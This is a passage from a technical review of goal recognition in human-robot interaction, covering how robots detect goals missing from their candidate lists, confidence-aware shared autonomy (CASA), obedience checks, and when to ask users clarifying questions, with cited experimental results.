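| Deception | The last stretch leads to a listed goal after all |
| Movement for its own sake | The person repeats a pattern and goes back over the same ground |
| Reaction to the robot | The behavior changes when the robot moves away |

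Masters and Vered found that researchers use "noise" for two of these causes, recorded actions that never happened and inefficient actions that did. They recommend using the word only for recording errors, because a recognizer that handles one kind of noise may not handle the other.

The shape of the path helps rule out wandering. The six steps toward the window (west, west, west, north, west, west) are a shortest path to the cell where the person now stands. Someone who picks every step at random takes a shortest path to wherever they end up only 6 percent of the time over six steps, and 0.1 percent over twelve. The walk is therefore probably an efficient route to somewhere, though a poor one to either wall.

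The robot can also rule out that the person is switching between the north wall (A) and the east wall (B). With $\beta = 1$, the total probability of a step north or east is 0.73 under either goal, so it stays the same whether the person switches once or repeatedly. Only one of the six steps goes north or east. The chance of at most one such step in six is 0.7 percent, and if the person repeats the six steps, the chance of so few falls to 0.007 percent. Someone who wanted both walls and headed for the northeast corner would step north or east even more often.

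A false belief is harder to distinguish from a missing goal. Suppose the person wants a coat that hangs on the north wall but believes it is by the window. Every step is as probable as it would be if the window were the goal, so watching the person walk doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference appears only on arrival, when the person either stays at the window or starts to search. One type of question in *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark on inferring people's goals and beliefs, uses this kind of evidence. After the person's belief about a container has been updated, the correct answer is that they want something they haven't yet seen, not anything inside it. *MindHelper* (2026), a test for household robots, likewise treats searching and repeated failed actions as signs of an unstated goal. A robot that only has to keep out of the way can wait to decide between the two explanations,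 since the person needs a clear path to the window in either case.

An observer can account for false beliefs by inferring the goal and the belief together. The method in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) evaluates every combination of a goal, a starting belief and a state of the world. To keep the number of beliefs finite, it divides $k$ equal units of belief among the $n$ possible states, which gives $\binom{n+k-1}{k}$ beliefs. If the coat could be in three places and belief is divided into three units, there are 10 possible beliefs. With two goals, the observer has $2 \times 10 \times 3 = 60$ combinations to compare. The method can recognize a mistaken person, but the person's true goal still has to be among the candidates.

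A check for behavior that fits no candidate goal may miss deception. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) base a model of strategic deception on goal recognition itself. Someone who knows how the observer reasons can choose steps that make a false goal look likely. If that goal is one of the candidates, the behavior fits it well until the person turns away from it.

### Inferring objectives and confidence together

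Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested how well $\beta$ reveals a missing objective. They worked with a robot arm that carries a cup. A person guides the arm by hand, and the robot infers what the person cares about. The robot describes a path $x$ by features, which are measurable quantities such as the cup's distance from the table, and gives the path a cost:

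$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(x)$$

Here $\Phi_i(x)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Each set of weights $\theta$ is a candidate goal. A goal is missing if it depends on a feature that the designer left out.

The probability of a demonstration follows the noisily rational model, applied to whole paths instead of single steps:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, C_\theta(x))}{\sum_{\bar{x}} \exp(-\beta\, C_\theta(\bar{x}))}$$

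The sum should cover every possible path, which is impossible to compute, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500 paths. They combined 19 sets of weights with nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100, and updated the probabilities of all 171 combinations by Bayes' rule. They gave every set of weights the same overall magnitude because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave the path probabilities unchanged, and the size of $\beta$ could not be interpreted.

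The robot flags a misfit if $\beta$ is low for every objective. More exactly, the most probable value of $\beta$ has to be below a threshold $\epsilon$ for each $\theta$ on the list:

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

This rule avoids the problem with normalized probabilities because it measures how well each objective fits by itself. We can apply it to the person walking to the window, with the same nine values of $\beta$, all equally probable at first. After six steps, the most probable $\beta$ is 0.3 for A and 0.01 for B. The rule would therefore raise the flag with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.2.

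Even a perfect demonstration can produce a low $\beta$. In one simulation, a computer generated an ideal path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. The posterior spread over all 19 objectives, with most of the probability on the lowest values of $\beta$.

### Demonstrations in four scenarios

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. In every scenario, the robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

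In the first scenario, the participants' objective was to keep the cup away from the laptop, and this objective was on the robot's list. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct objective. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot used all 12 together, it still found the correct objective, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

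In the second, the participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list. No listed objective stood out, and $\beta$ was correctly low. Adding the other demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest value of $\beta$.

The third scenario had the same instruction, but the participants stood somewhere else. Some of the paths that avoided a participant's body also stayed well away from the laptop, and for these the robot became highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The two features were correlated along these paths, so a listed objective explained behavior that had a different purpose. The other participants took the shortest way around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and for them $\beta$ was correctly low. With all 12 demonstrations, confidence stayed low overall, although the laptop objective had a slightly higher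 $\beta$ than the rest.

The fourth scenario produced the opposite problem. Participants kept the cup close to the table, an objective that was on the robot's list. Under the robot's formula, the best path goes straight down to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration did not clearly identify the objective. All 12 demonstrations together did, with a reasonably high $\beta$.

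More demonstrations helped in both difficult scenarios. In the fourth, they averaged out differences between people, but in the third, they helped only because some participants happened to ignore the laptop. If everyone had taken the wide route, further demonstrations would have increased the robot's confidence in the wrong objective. Breaking the correlation requires changing the situation, for example by moving the laptop and watching whether the paths move with it.

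### Learning less from unexplained corrections

People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it works. The robot then has to respond within moments, which leaves no time to update a large table of probabilities. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate $\beta$ from how efficiently the person pushed:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

$u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the weakest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of components in a push, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how heavily effort is penalized. If someone pushes the cup straight down, nearly all the effort goes into bringing it closer to the table, and $\hat{\beta}$ is high. If someone twists the cup upright and it happens to sink a little, a much weaker push would have lowered it as far, and $\hat{\beta}$ is low.

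The robot next computes $w$, the probability that a listed feature explains the push, from $\hat{\beta}$ and the change in the features. It uses $w$ to scale what it learns:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, w\, \big(\Phi(x_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(x_{\text{planned}})\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the usual step size. When $w$ is 1, this is the ordinary learning rule, which treats every push as meaningful, and when $w$ is 0, the weights don't change.

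To test how $\hat{\beta}$ behaves, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 other people. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the corrections, while participants pushed it to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from their bodies. Afterward, the researchers removed different features from the robot's list and recalculated $\hat{\beta}$ for the same pushes. The same push could therefore be an explained correction with one list and an unexplained correction with another.

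The estimate was significantly higher when the relevant feature was on the list ($F(1,521) = 9.91$, $p = 0.0017$). Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero. Explained pushes averaged higher but varied widely, because some people pushed more skillfully than others. A difference between averages is weaker evidence than a low error rate, and a clumsy push toward a listed goal can still look unexplained. In the recordings, unexplained pushes also changed the listed features by more than a negligible amount. The scaling therefore matters, because a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

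A third group of 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the relevant feature was on the robot's list in one task and missing in the other. Each participant worked with both a robot that estimated $\beta$ and one that kept it fixed. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path it should have taken.

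Estimating $\beta$ significantly lowered regret when the feature was missing ($p = 0.001$), but made no significant difference when the feature was on the list ($p = 0.9991$). The robot that estimated $\beta$ also changed its weights less erratically when corrections were unexplained, and participants reported less unintended learning. They saw no significant difference in how well the two robots completed the task or understood what participants wanted.

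The robot avoided learning the wrong objective in these results, but it didn't learn the right one because it still had no feature for what the person wanted. The participants also weren't pursuing their own goals, since the researchers showed them the correct path in advance so that everyone would teach the same objective. People at home may be less consistent about what they want, which would make explained corrections look more like unexplained ones.

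### When low confidence has another cause

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge two fundamental limits, one of which is that a rich enough list of features can explain almost any behavior. A strange path stands out when the robot has only three features, but with three hundred, some combination of weights will probably fit it, and the robot will mistake a missing objective for slight noise. Each demonstration might then fit some objective, so only a large and varied set of demonstrations would reveal that no single objective fits them all. Adding features to avoid missing goals therefore makes any goals that are still missing harder to detect.

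A low $\beta$ also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act, because $\beta$ combines both kinds of error into one number. The people who lowered the cup gradually were pursuing a listed objective, but not in the way the formula predicted.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single $\beta$ with one for each feature, which measures how much attention the person paid to that feature. This shows where the fit is poor, but not whether the person was indifferent to the feature or merely inattentive, because the attention $\beta_i$ and the weight $\theta_i$ appear only as a product in the formula for a demonstration's probability. For example, if the product is zero for a feature involving a laptop, the path looks the same whether the person didn't care about the laptop or cared but forgot to watch it.

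Merker and colleagues first measure how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop three times, distances of 29, 30 and 31 centimeters suggest that the person was controlling the distance, while 10, 25 and 40 centimeters suggest that they weren't. What counts as a large variation depends on the feature, so the method simulates many paths that optimize the feature and many that don't, then compares the real variation with both groups. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these demonstrations slightly improved the learned objective, while new demonstrations given without this guidance made it slightly worse.

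In the follow-up *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot discards what it has learned about any feature it believes the person neglected. When it wrongly judged that a well-taught feature had been neglected, it performed worse until new answers replaced the lost information. The robot also considers only the features on its list, so it can distinguish indifference from inattention but can't detect an objective that depends on anything not listed.

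### Habits that look like misfit

A better model of how people act can remove some false alarms. Elhadad and colleagues give an example of a habit that their recognizer, GRAIL, can learn. A person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally long, but the person always takes the one through a park to the north. When the person walks east, a recognizer that uses only distance can't distinguish between the two goals, while one that has learned the habit rates the workplace as more likely.

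Elhadad and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two goals and an agent that always preferred one of several equally short routes. The recognizers received 20 to 40 percent of each path. All three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly, while an older recognizer trained to expect efficient behavior had F1 scores between about 0.3 and 0.5, close to guessing. GRAIL's advantage was smaller when the agent had no such preference. With six goals and 30 percent of each path visible, the older recognizer scored 0.87 and the versions of GRAIL scored 0.79, 0.89 and 0.92.

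The researchers wrote the habits themselves and used the same ones in the training and test paths, so the perfect scores show that the method can learn a habit included in its training data. A robot watching a stranger would have no training paths showing that person's habits. Elhadad and colleagues also say that recognizing unlisted goals would require additional tools such as novelty detection.

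One such tool could use GRAIL's own score for each goal, which is the average squared difference between the actions its model predicts and the actions it observes. A designer could measure this error for many people with listed goals, then flag anyone whose error is unusually large for every goal. This would work only if the recordings were labeled correctly. If some people in the north-wall recordings had stopped at the window on the way, the model would learn that detour as normal for people going to the north wall, and someone who only wanted the window would no longer look unusual.

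### Movement as its own goal

Some behavior has no destination, such as dancing, exercising or pacing during a phone call. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied when observers conclude this. In their first experiment, 128 adults watched a cartoon character jump, slide left, jump and slide right. For 26 of them, the scene included colored balls and boxes, and the movements sorted the balls by color. All 26 said that sorting was the goal. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty scene, and 50 of them said that the character simply intended to make the movements.

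Nothing visible in the scene explained the behavior, but about a third of the same 102 viewers (33) proposed an external goal, such as reaching something overhead or looking over an obstacle. Seven of these 33 also named the movement itself as a possible goal. Only two viewers said the character had no intention, and two said they didn't know.

The explanation people chose also affected what they expected next. Schachner and Carey excluded from this comparison the seven viewers who had named both kinds of goal. Of the 43 others who thought the movement was the goal, 36 expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had proposed an external goal for the same empty scene, 15 expected it to continue, which is no better than chance.

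In two further experiments, people inferred that movement was itself the goal only when it was intentional and was an inefficient way to reach any plausible external goal. When the character was asleep and a machine pushed it along the same path, none of 30 viewers said that the movement was the goal, compared with 14 of 30 when the character moved by itself. In the last experiment, the character carried a star toward a box marked with a star. None of 30 viewers said that movement was the goal when the character only moved toward the box. Between 10 and 13 of 30 did when it also moved away from the box, and further repetition made no consistent difference.

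Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Any movement could be someone's goal, so the prior for such goals has to be divided among a huge number of patterns. The robot can make the same calculation by dividing a prior of 5 percent among the 4,096 possible patterns of six steps, which gives each about 0.001 percent. The pattern that matches the person's six steps predicts them perfectly, but a west-wall goal with a prior of 5 percent is still 35 times as probable. If the person repeats all six steps exactly, the pattern becomes about three times as probable as the west-wall goal, because even someone heading straight for the window would rarely repeat them so precisely. The robot can tell which goal is right once the person reaches the window, because someone who came for the window stops there, while someone following a pattern goes on or turns back.

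### Testing a detector by withholding goals

None of these methods comes with an error rate that a designer can rely on in a new room. A designer can measure one by extending the way Bobu and colleagues removed features from recorded data:

1. Record many people pursuing known goals. Assign the goals or ask about them afterward.
2. Set aside some of the people for the final test, and use the rest to choose the model and the threshold.
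3. Remove one goal from the robot's list.
4. Run the detector on the people who were pursuing that goal. Every walk without an alarm is a missed detection.
5. Run it with the same shortened list on the people whose goals are still listed. Every alarm is a false one.
6. Put the goal back, remove another, and repeat.

The recordings should include people whose goals are listed but whose behavior fits poorly for other reasons, such as a detour around a spill, a habit or a change of mind. A detector that raises an alarm for all of them detects misfit but doesn't identify missing goals. The designer should also record how long each alarm takes, because an alarm after the robot has put down its crate is too late.

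In the two-wall example, suppose everyone moves as the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ describes, and the robot uses the flag rule from Bobu and colleagues with the nine values of $\beta$. To test the rule, the designer withholds two goals, the window in the west wall and the northwest corner. The false alarms come from people heading for the north wall.

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Steps seen | Missed, window | Missed, corner | False alarms |
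|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 16% | 71% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5% | 70% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 38% | 89% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 24% | 93% | 3% |

The detector works fairly well for the window and badly for the corner. About half the steps toward the corner go north, so the north wall explains them reasonably well, just as protecting the laptop explained some of the paths that avoided a participant's body. Observing more steps doesn't solve this, because the most probable $\beta$ for the north wall settles at 1, above both thresholds. An average over the two withheld goals would hide the failure, so the designer should report each goal separately.

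The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common missing goals are. Suppose one person in 20 is heading for the window and the rest are heading for listed goals. After 12 steps, 24 percent of the alarms at the higher threshold would be correct, compared with 59 percent at the lower one. But the lower threshold misses about five times as many people heading for the window.

The designer thought of and recorded every withheld goal, so the measured rate of missed detections is an estimate only for known kinds of goals. The rate may be higher for goals that nobody anticipated, because they may resemble the listed ones more closely or people may pursue them in less familiar ways.

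## Asking, stepping back and returning control

An alarm rarely comes with an explanation, and the robot usually has to act before it can find one. It has five immediate options. What each costs the person depends on whether a goal really is missing:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if a goal is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | An interruption | An interruption, wasted if the question offers only listed goals |
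| Pause | A wait for help that the robot could have given | Little, unless the robot stops in the way |
| Ignore the input | The person has to repeat a meaningful signal | No help, though the robot doesn't learn a wrong goal |
| Carry on under prior beliefs | Little | The robot keeps serving the wrong goals |
| Hand back control | Work that the robot could have done | No help, but no hindrance either |

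Ignoring the input means leaving the unexplained action out of the inference. Similarly, the robot arm in experiments by Bobu and colleagues learned less from pushes that no listed feature explained. Ignoring the input suits an isolated odd action, such as a stumble. Carrying on under prior beliefs means also discarding the posterior and acting on the probabilities from before the first observation. This suits a suspected sensor fault, because the observations are then unreliable. Pausing suits a robot that has time to spare and isn't in anyone's way.

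Handing back control suits a robot that a person is operating if enough alarms are correct. Let $p$ be the share of correct alarms, $w$ the harm from helping with the wrong goal and $h$ the harm from withholding useful help. Handing back control is better on average when $pw > (1-p)h$. In the test that withheld the window from the robot's list, 24 percent of the alarms after 12 steps were correct at the higher threshold, so helping with the wrong goal would have to do at least 3.2 times as much harm as withholding useful help. At the lower threshold, 59 percent were correct, so it would have to do at least 0.7 times as much harm.

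### Control that depends on confidence

In shared autonomy, a person steers a machine, such as a robot arm on a wheelchair, and the machine adds its own movements toward the goal it infers. If the person's goal isn't one of the machine's candidate goals, the machine pulls toward something else. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) proposes Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), in which the machine's share of control depends on how well the most probable candidate goal explains the person's input.

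CASA represents each listed goal $\theta$ by a cost function $C_\theta$ over paths, which can describe a place to reach or a skill such as pouring. It first works out how much the person's path has wasted:

$$S_\theta = C_\theta(\text{path so far}) + C_\theta(\text{best completion}) - C_\theta(\text{best full path})$$

Under the noisily rational model, and with a standard approximation for continuous movement, the likelihood varies with $\beta$ as $\beta^{tk/2}\exp(-\beta S_\theta)$. Here $t$ is the number of time steps and $k$ is the number of components in each action. This is highest at $\beta = tk/(2S_\theta)$. Zurek and colleagues add a constant $\lambda$, which comes from a prior that favors low confidence and keeps the estimate finite when the path is perfect:

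$$\hat{\beta}_\theta = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + S_\theta)}$$

Confidence is therefore high when the operator wastes little effort per time step. Dividing by time matters because even a good operator wastes a little at each step, so the total grows during a long task.

CASA then blends the person's action with the best action for the most probable goal, using that goal's $\hat{\beta}$:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\hat{\beta}}\right)$$

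The person has full control when $\hat{\beta}$ is 1 or less, half when it is 2, and a fifth when it is 5. CASA flags a missing goal using much the same rule as Bobu and colleagues, with a threshold $\epsilon$ for $\hat{\beta}$, and then asks for demonstrations. A designer might set $\epsilon$ well below 1, since demonstrations take effort, while a shift in control is easy to reverse.

Suppose the person heading for the window is steering a powered wheelchair with CASA, one cell at a time, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. After the six steps, the waste is 5 for the north wall (A) and 11 for the east wall (B). This gives a $\hat{\beta}$ of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the person has full control. A chair that set its share of control by the posterior, which is 0.9975 for A after the same steps, would take almost all the control and drive the person north. If the person had instead gone six cells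 straight north, $\hat{\beta}$ for A would be 6 and the CASA chair would do five sixths of the steering.

If the person in the same example repeats the six steps, $\hat{\beta}$ for A rises to 1.09 and the chair starts to pull slightly north. Measuring distance in half-cells would double the waste and lower $\hat{\beta}$ to 0.57, even though the person's behavior is the same. The cutoff at 1 is therefore meaningful only once the designer has chosen a suitable scale for the costs, for instance by testing it on recordings of people pursuing listed goals.

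### What happened when people used it

Zurek and colleagues first ran a case study in which a simulated seven-joint arm followed an ideal path to a goal missing from its list of two. The posterior of one listed goal quickly went to 1, so a rule based on the posterior would have left the person with no control. But $\hat{\beta}$ stayed low for both listed goals, so CASA would have left the person in full control.

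The study also tested policy blending, an older method that keeps $\beta$ at 1 and takes more control as the arm gets closer to the inferred goal. The route to the missing goal passed near a listed one, so policy blending took over and steered the arm to the listed goal.

In the user study, 11 people, most with a technical background, steered the simulated arm from a keyboard. They reached for a listed goal, reached for an unlisted one, and poured from a cup, which was also an unlisted skill. Each person did the tasks with no assistance, with policy blending and with CASA, in varying order. The researchers showed them an example path before each task, then measured how far they strayed from it (error) and how many keys they pressed (effort).

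With the listed goal, CASA reduced both effort ($p < 0.0001$) and error ($p = 0.0013$) compared with no assistance, and performed about as well as policy blending. On the two unlisted tasks, CASA required less effort ($p = 0.0005$) and led to less error ($p = 0.005$) than policy blending. Its results on those tasks were close to those with no assistance, as expected of a method that hands back control. Policy blending scored better on the efficiency of movement during pouring, but only because it forced people toward the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

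The participants then gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task. CASA learned from these demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that makes them probable, and added the result to its list. In the case study, confidence in the new goals rose as the person moved, and CASA began to help. In the user study, learning reduced effort but not error for the unlisted goal. On the harder pouring task, CASA now outperformed unassisted control.

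Participants gave every method low ratings for understanding and usefulness on the unlisted tasks until CASA had learned those tasks. Handing back control prevents interference, but people don't find it helpful.

This was a small study in a simulator. Zurek and colleagues warn that CASA might mistake a very noisy operator for someone with a new goal, so a person with unsteady hands could lose assistance that they need more than most people do.

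The robot in *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) returns control to the person when their input resembles no earlier session. It learns from every session, whether the task is new or familiar, without a separate demonstration phase.

### The cost of keeping control

An experiment with a real robot arm shows how unpleasant wrong help can be. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object behind two others. The assistance had only the two front objects as candidate goals, so it kept pulling the arm toward them. People could still override it because the robot's share of control never exceeded 80 percent.

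| Average rating, 1 to 7 | No assistance | Assistance with the goal missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 2.06 |
| Speed | 4.61 | 2.06 |

Nobody preferred this assistance, and one person thought it made the task impossible. The task was deliberately easy to do by hand, so it shows the effect of handing back control under favorable conditions. In another task, where people moved two objects onto pedestals and the list of candidate goals was complete, the same assistance required significantly less joystick input than unassisted control. With a false alarm there, the person would have lost that benefit. Preferences also differ between people, since three of the 18 preferred to work without assistance in every task, even when the list was complete.

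The person can sometimes notice the error before the robot does, but only if the robot's guess about their goal is visible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) explains that users can't easily tell that the robot has misread their goal until its motion clearly departs from what they wanted. It proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its guess obvious early, so the person can correct it sooner.

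### Obeying orders that the model can't explain

Some robots take orders instead of joystick movements, and they hand back control by obeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives orders and a robot that can follow each one or choose another action. An action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives poor orders, the best such robot outperforms one that always obeys by sometimes disobeying.

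This advantage can disappear when the robot's model lacks features that the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked such features obeyed less often than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is much safer than having too few.

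Suppose a robot follows an order only if some set of weights on the features it knows makes the ordered action the best one. If it knows only the height of a cup, it can make sense of an order to hold the cup as high or as low as possible, but no weight on height makes a position in between the single best choice. The robot will therefore treat an order for a middle position as a mistake, even if the person wants that position for its distance from a lamp.

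Milli and colleagues turn this into a check for robots that use maximum likelihood, meaning the weights that make the orders most probable. Such a robot obeys its first order whenever any weights could make that order best. The check works as follows:

1. Obey the first ten orders.
2. For each of them, work out whether the robot would have obeyed if it had been the first.
3. If the share of such orders is not close to one, features are probably missing, so keep obeying.
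4. Otherwise, start acting on the estimated weights.

In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The check also works without a precise estimate of how noisy the person's behavior is, because a wrong noise level only rescales the weights without changing the robot's choices.

However, the check can miss a small gap. If a robot chooses among ten actions and knows nine of the ten relevant features, each action is almost always the best for some weights, so the robot would pass the check despite the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method.

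Obedience is not always a safe default. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

### When a question is worth the interruption

CASA and the obedience check both assume that someone is operating the robot. The person walking to the window isn't steering the robot or giving it orders, so the robot has no control to give back. It can still keep the person's options open, look for more evidence, or ask.

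Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory to decide when to ask. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability of goal $\theta$ and $U(\theta, a)$ the value of action $a$ if that is the goal. The best the robot can expect without asking is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

The value of a question $q$ is the expected improvement after the answer $y$, which changes the probabilities to $b_y$:

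$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The robot asks a question when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. An answer that wouldn't change the robot's action has no value, even if the robot is very uncertain.

The robot with the crate can use this rule. Suppose it can put the crate down in front of the window at no cost, or carry it to a storage corner at a cost of 1. If the person's goal is unlisted, assume that a crate in front of the window blocks them, at a cost of 10. The value of asking then depends on the probability of the catch-all hypothesis:

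| Probability of an unlisted goal | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with a truthful answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (closed list) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.997 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

With a closed list, the robot sees no reason to ask and blocks the window. The direction-keeping catch-all gives a probability of 0.36 after six steps, and at that level asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.64. At 0.997, the robot should carry the crate to the corner without asking. It can tell that the window is a bad place for the crate without knowing where the person is going.

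Dong and colleagues tested the rule on language models in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best of several tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In one series of tests with five different penalties for asking a question, it beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties. At the two highest, it lost to the best alternative but beat the second best, so models using the rule may ask too many questions when the penalty is high. The rule's calculation also covers only a given set of goals, so it has the problem in the table's first row.

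Active goal recognition, in which the observer moves to get a better view, can have the same problem. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) rewards the observer for a high sum of squared goal probabilities, which is greatest when one goal is certain. On a large grid with three candidate goals, its planner identified the goal in 86 percent of trials when the observer started nearby, compared with 28 percent for an observer that moved at random and used an older inference method. When the observer started ten cells away, the planner succeeded in only 30 percent of trials, while a simple rule of approaching the person's most likely position succeeded in 60 percent.

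The method assumes that the true goal is listed and that the person doesn't react to being watched. With a posterior of 0.9975 for the north wall, the crate robot's squared probabilities add up to 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, so it would gain almost nothing from a closer look, even though its answer is wrong.

### Asking less often and at the right time

A robot also needs a realistic estimate of how much a question burdens the user. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) assign a higher burden to questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. They consider a question worth asking if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. They tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to one to three questions reduced the burden on users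 by 36 to 73 percent and preserved 86 to 94 percent of the task reward. A strict limit therefore sacrifices fairly little task reward, at least for software agents whose users always reply.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) set a high penalty for asking another question just after one has been asked, then lower it steadily to a fixed minimum.

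Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, distinguish the losses from delay, searching for the answer, interrupting someone and taking up their time with a reply. They show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The crate robot could therefore ask while it is still crossing the room, and withdraw the question if the person reaches the window first. When several agents share one person's attention, which question that person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took this into account had an average loss 18 to 31 percent lower than three common rules for when to ask.

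### Questions that leave room for another answer

The wording of a question matters as much as its timing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, argue that a robot should look again when the missing information is in the world, and ask when only the person has it. In one scene, a user wanted a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. Two versions of the robot asked only about the boxes they could see, and chose the wrong box after the user answered. A third version told the user that the tablets weren't in view, and when the user repeated the request, it searched further and found them.

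Each version had only one trial per scene, so the result illustrates how a question that lists goals can get a misleading answer, but it doesn't measure a success rate. If the crate robot asks "Are you going to the north wall or the east wall?", a polite person might name the nearer one, whereas they could mention the window if it asked "Where are you going?"

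## Finding the goal that was missing

If the person answers "to the window", the robot can add the window to its list. If nobody answers, the robot has to find the missing goal some other way. Researchers use words like "dynamic" and "open-ended" for three different problems here:

- **Supplied goals:** someone gives the observer an updated list.
- **Combined goals:** the observer builds new goals out of ones it already knows.
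- **Invented goals:** the observer comes up with goals that nobody has listed.

A robot that has never heard of the window has to invent a goal, but much of the recent progress concerns supplied goals.

### When someone supplies the new goals

*ODGR* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2024) defines Online Dynamic Goal Recognition, in which the list of candidate goals changes over time. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a service robot that recognizes dishes from a recipe book, and someone then adds a recipe to the book. Many recognizers that learn from data train a separate model for each goal, so a new recipe requires more training.

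Online Dynamic Goal Recognition divides the work into three phases:

1. Domain learning: the recognizer learns how the environment works.
2. Goal adaptation: it receives a set of goals and prepares to recognize them.
3. Inference: it receives observations and returns the goal from the current set that explains them best.

The new goals arrive before the observations, so the robot learns about the new dish from the book and not from watching the cook.

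GRAML speeds up goal adaptation. It trains a neural network to turn each path into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that paths to the same goal have similar embeddings. For a new goal it can then work from a single example path. It compares the embedding $v$ of the observed path with the embedding $v'$ of each example:

$$\text{similarity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i |v_i - v'_i|\Big)$$

The similarity is 1 when the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. GRAML returns the goal whose examples have the highest average similarity.

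Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments with three to nine goals at a time. In a parking task with five goals, an older method needed ten hours to adapt to a new set. A variant designed to adapt faster still exceeded the two-hour limit, while GRAML took 36 seconds. Given the whole path, GRAML was right 89 percent of the time in this task, and the variant 71 percent. In simple grid worlds, an older method was more accurate, at 90 percent to GRAML's 82 percent.

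GRAML computes a separate similarity score for each goal, so low scores for all of them could indicate that none fits. If the observed path is at a distance of 3 from one goal's example and 4 from the other's, the similarities are only 0.05 and 0.02, but GRAML still returns the first goal. A designer could require a minimum similarity, but the published accuracy figures don't show how well this would work, because every test path led to a goal in the supplied set. The benchmark in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) also tests only paths that lead to supplied goals. A low similarity would also be ambiguous, because Shamir and Mirsky warn that the network may fail to recognize a listed goal if goals of that kind were rare in its training.

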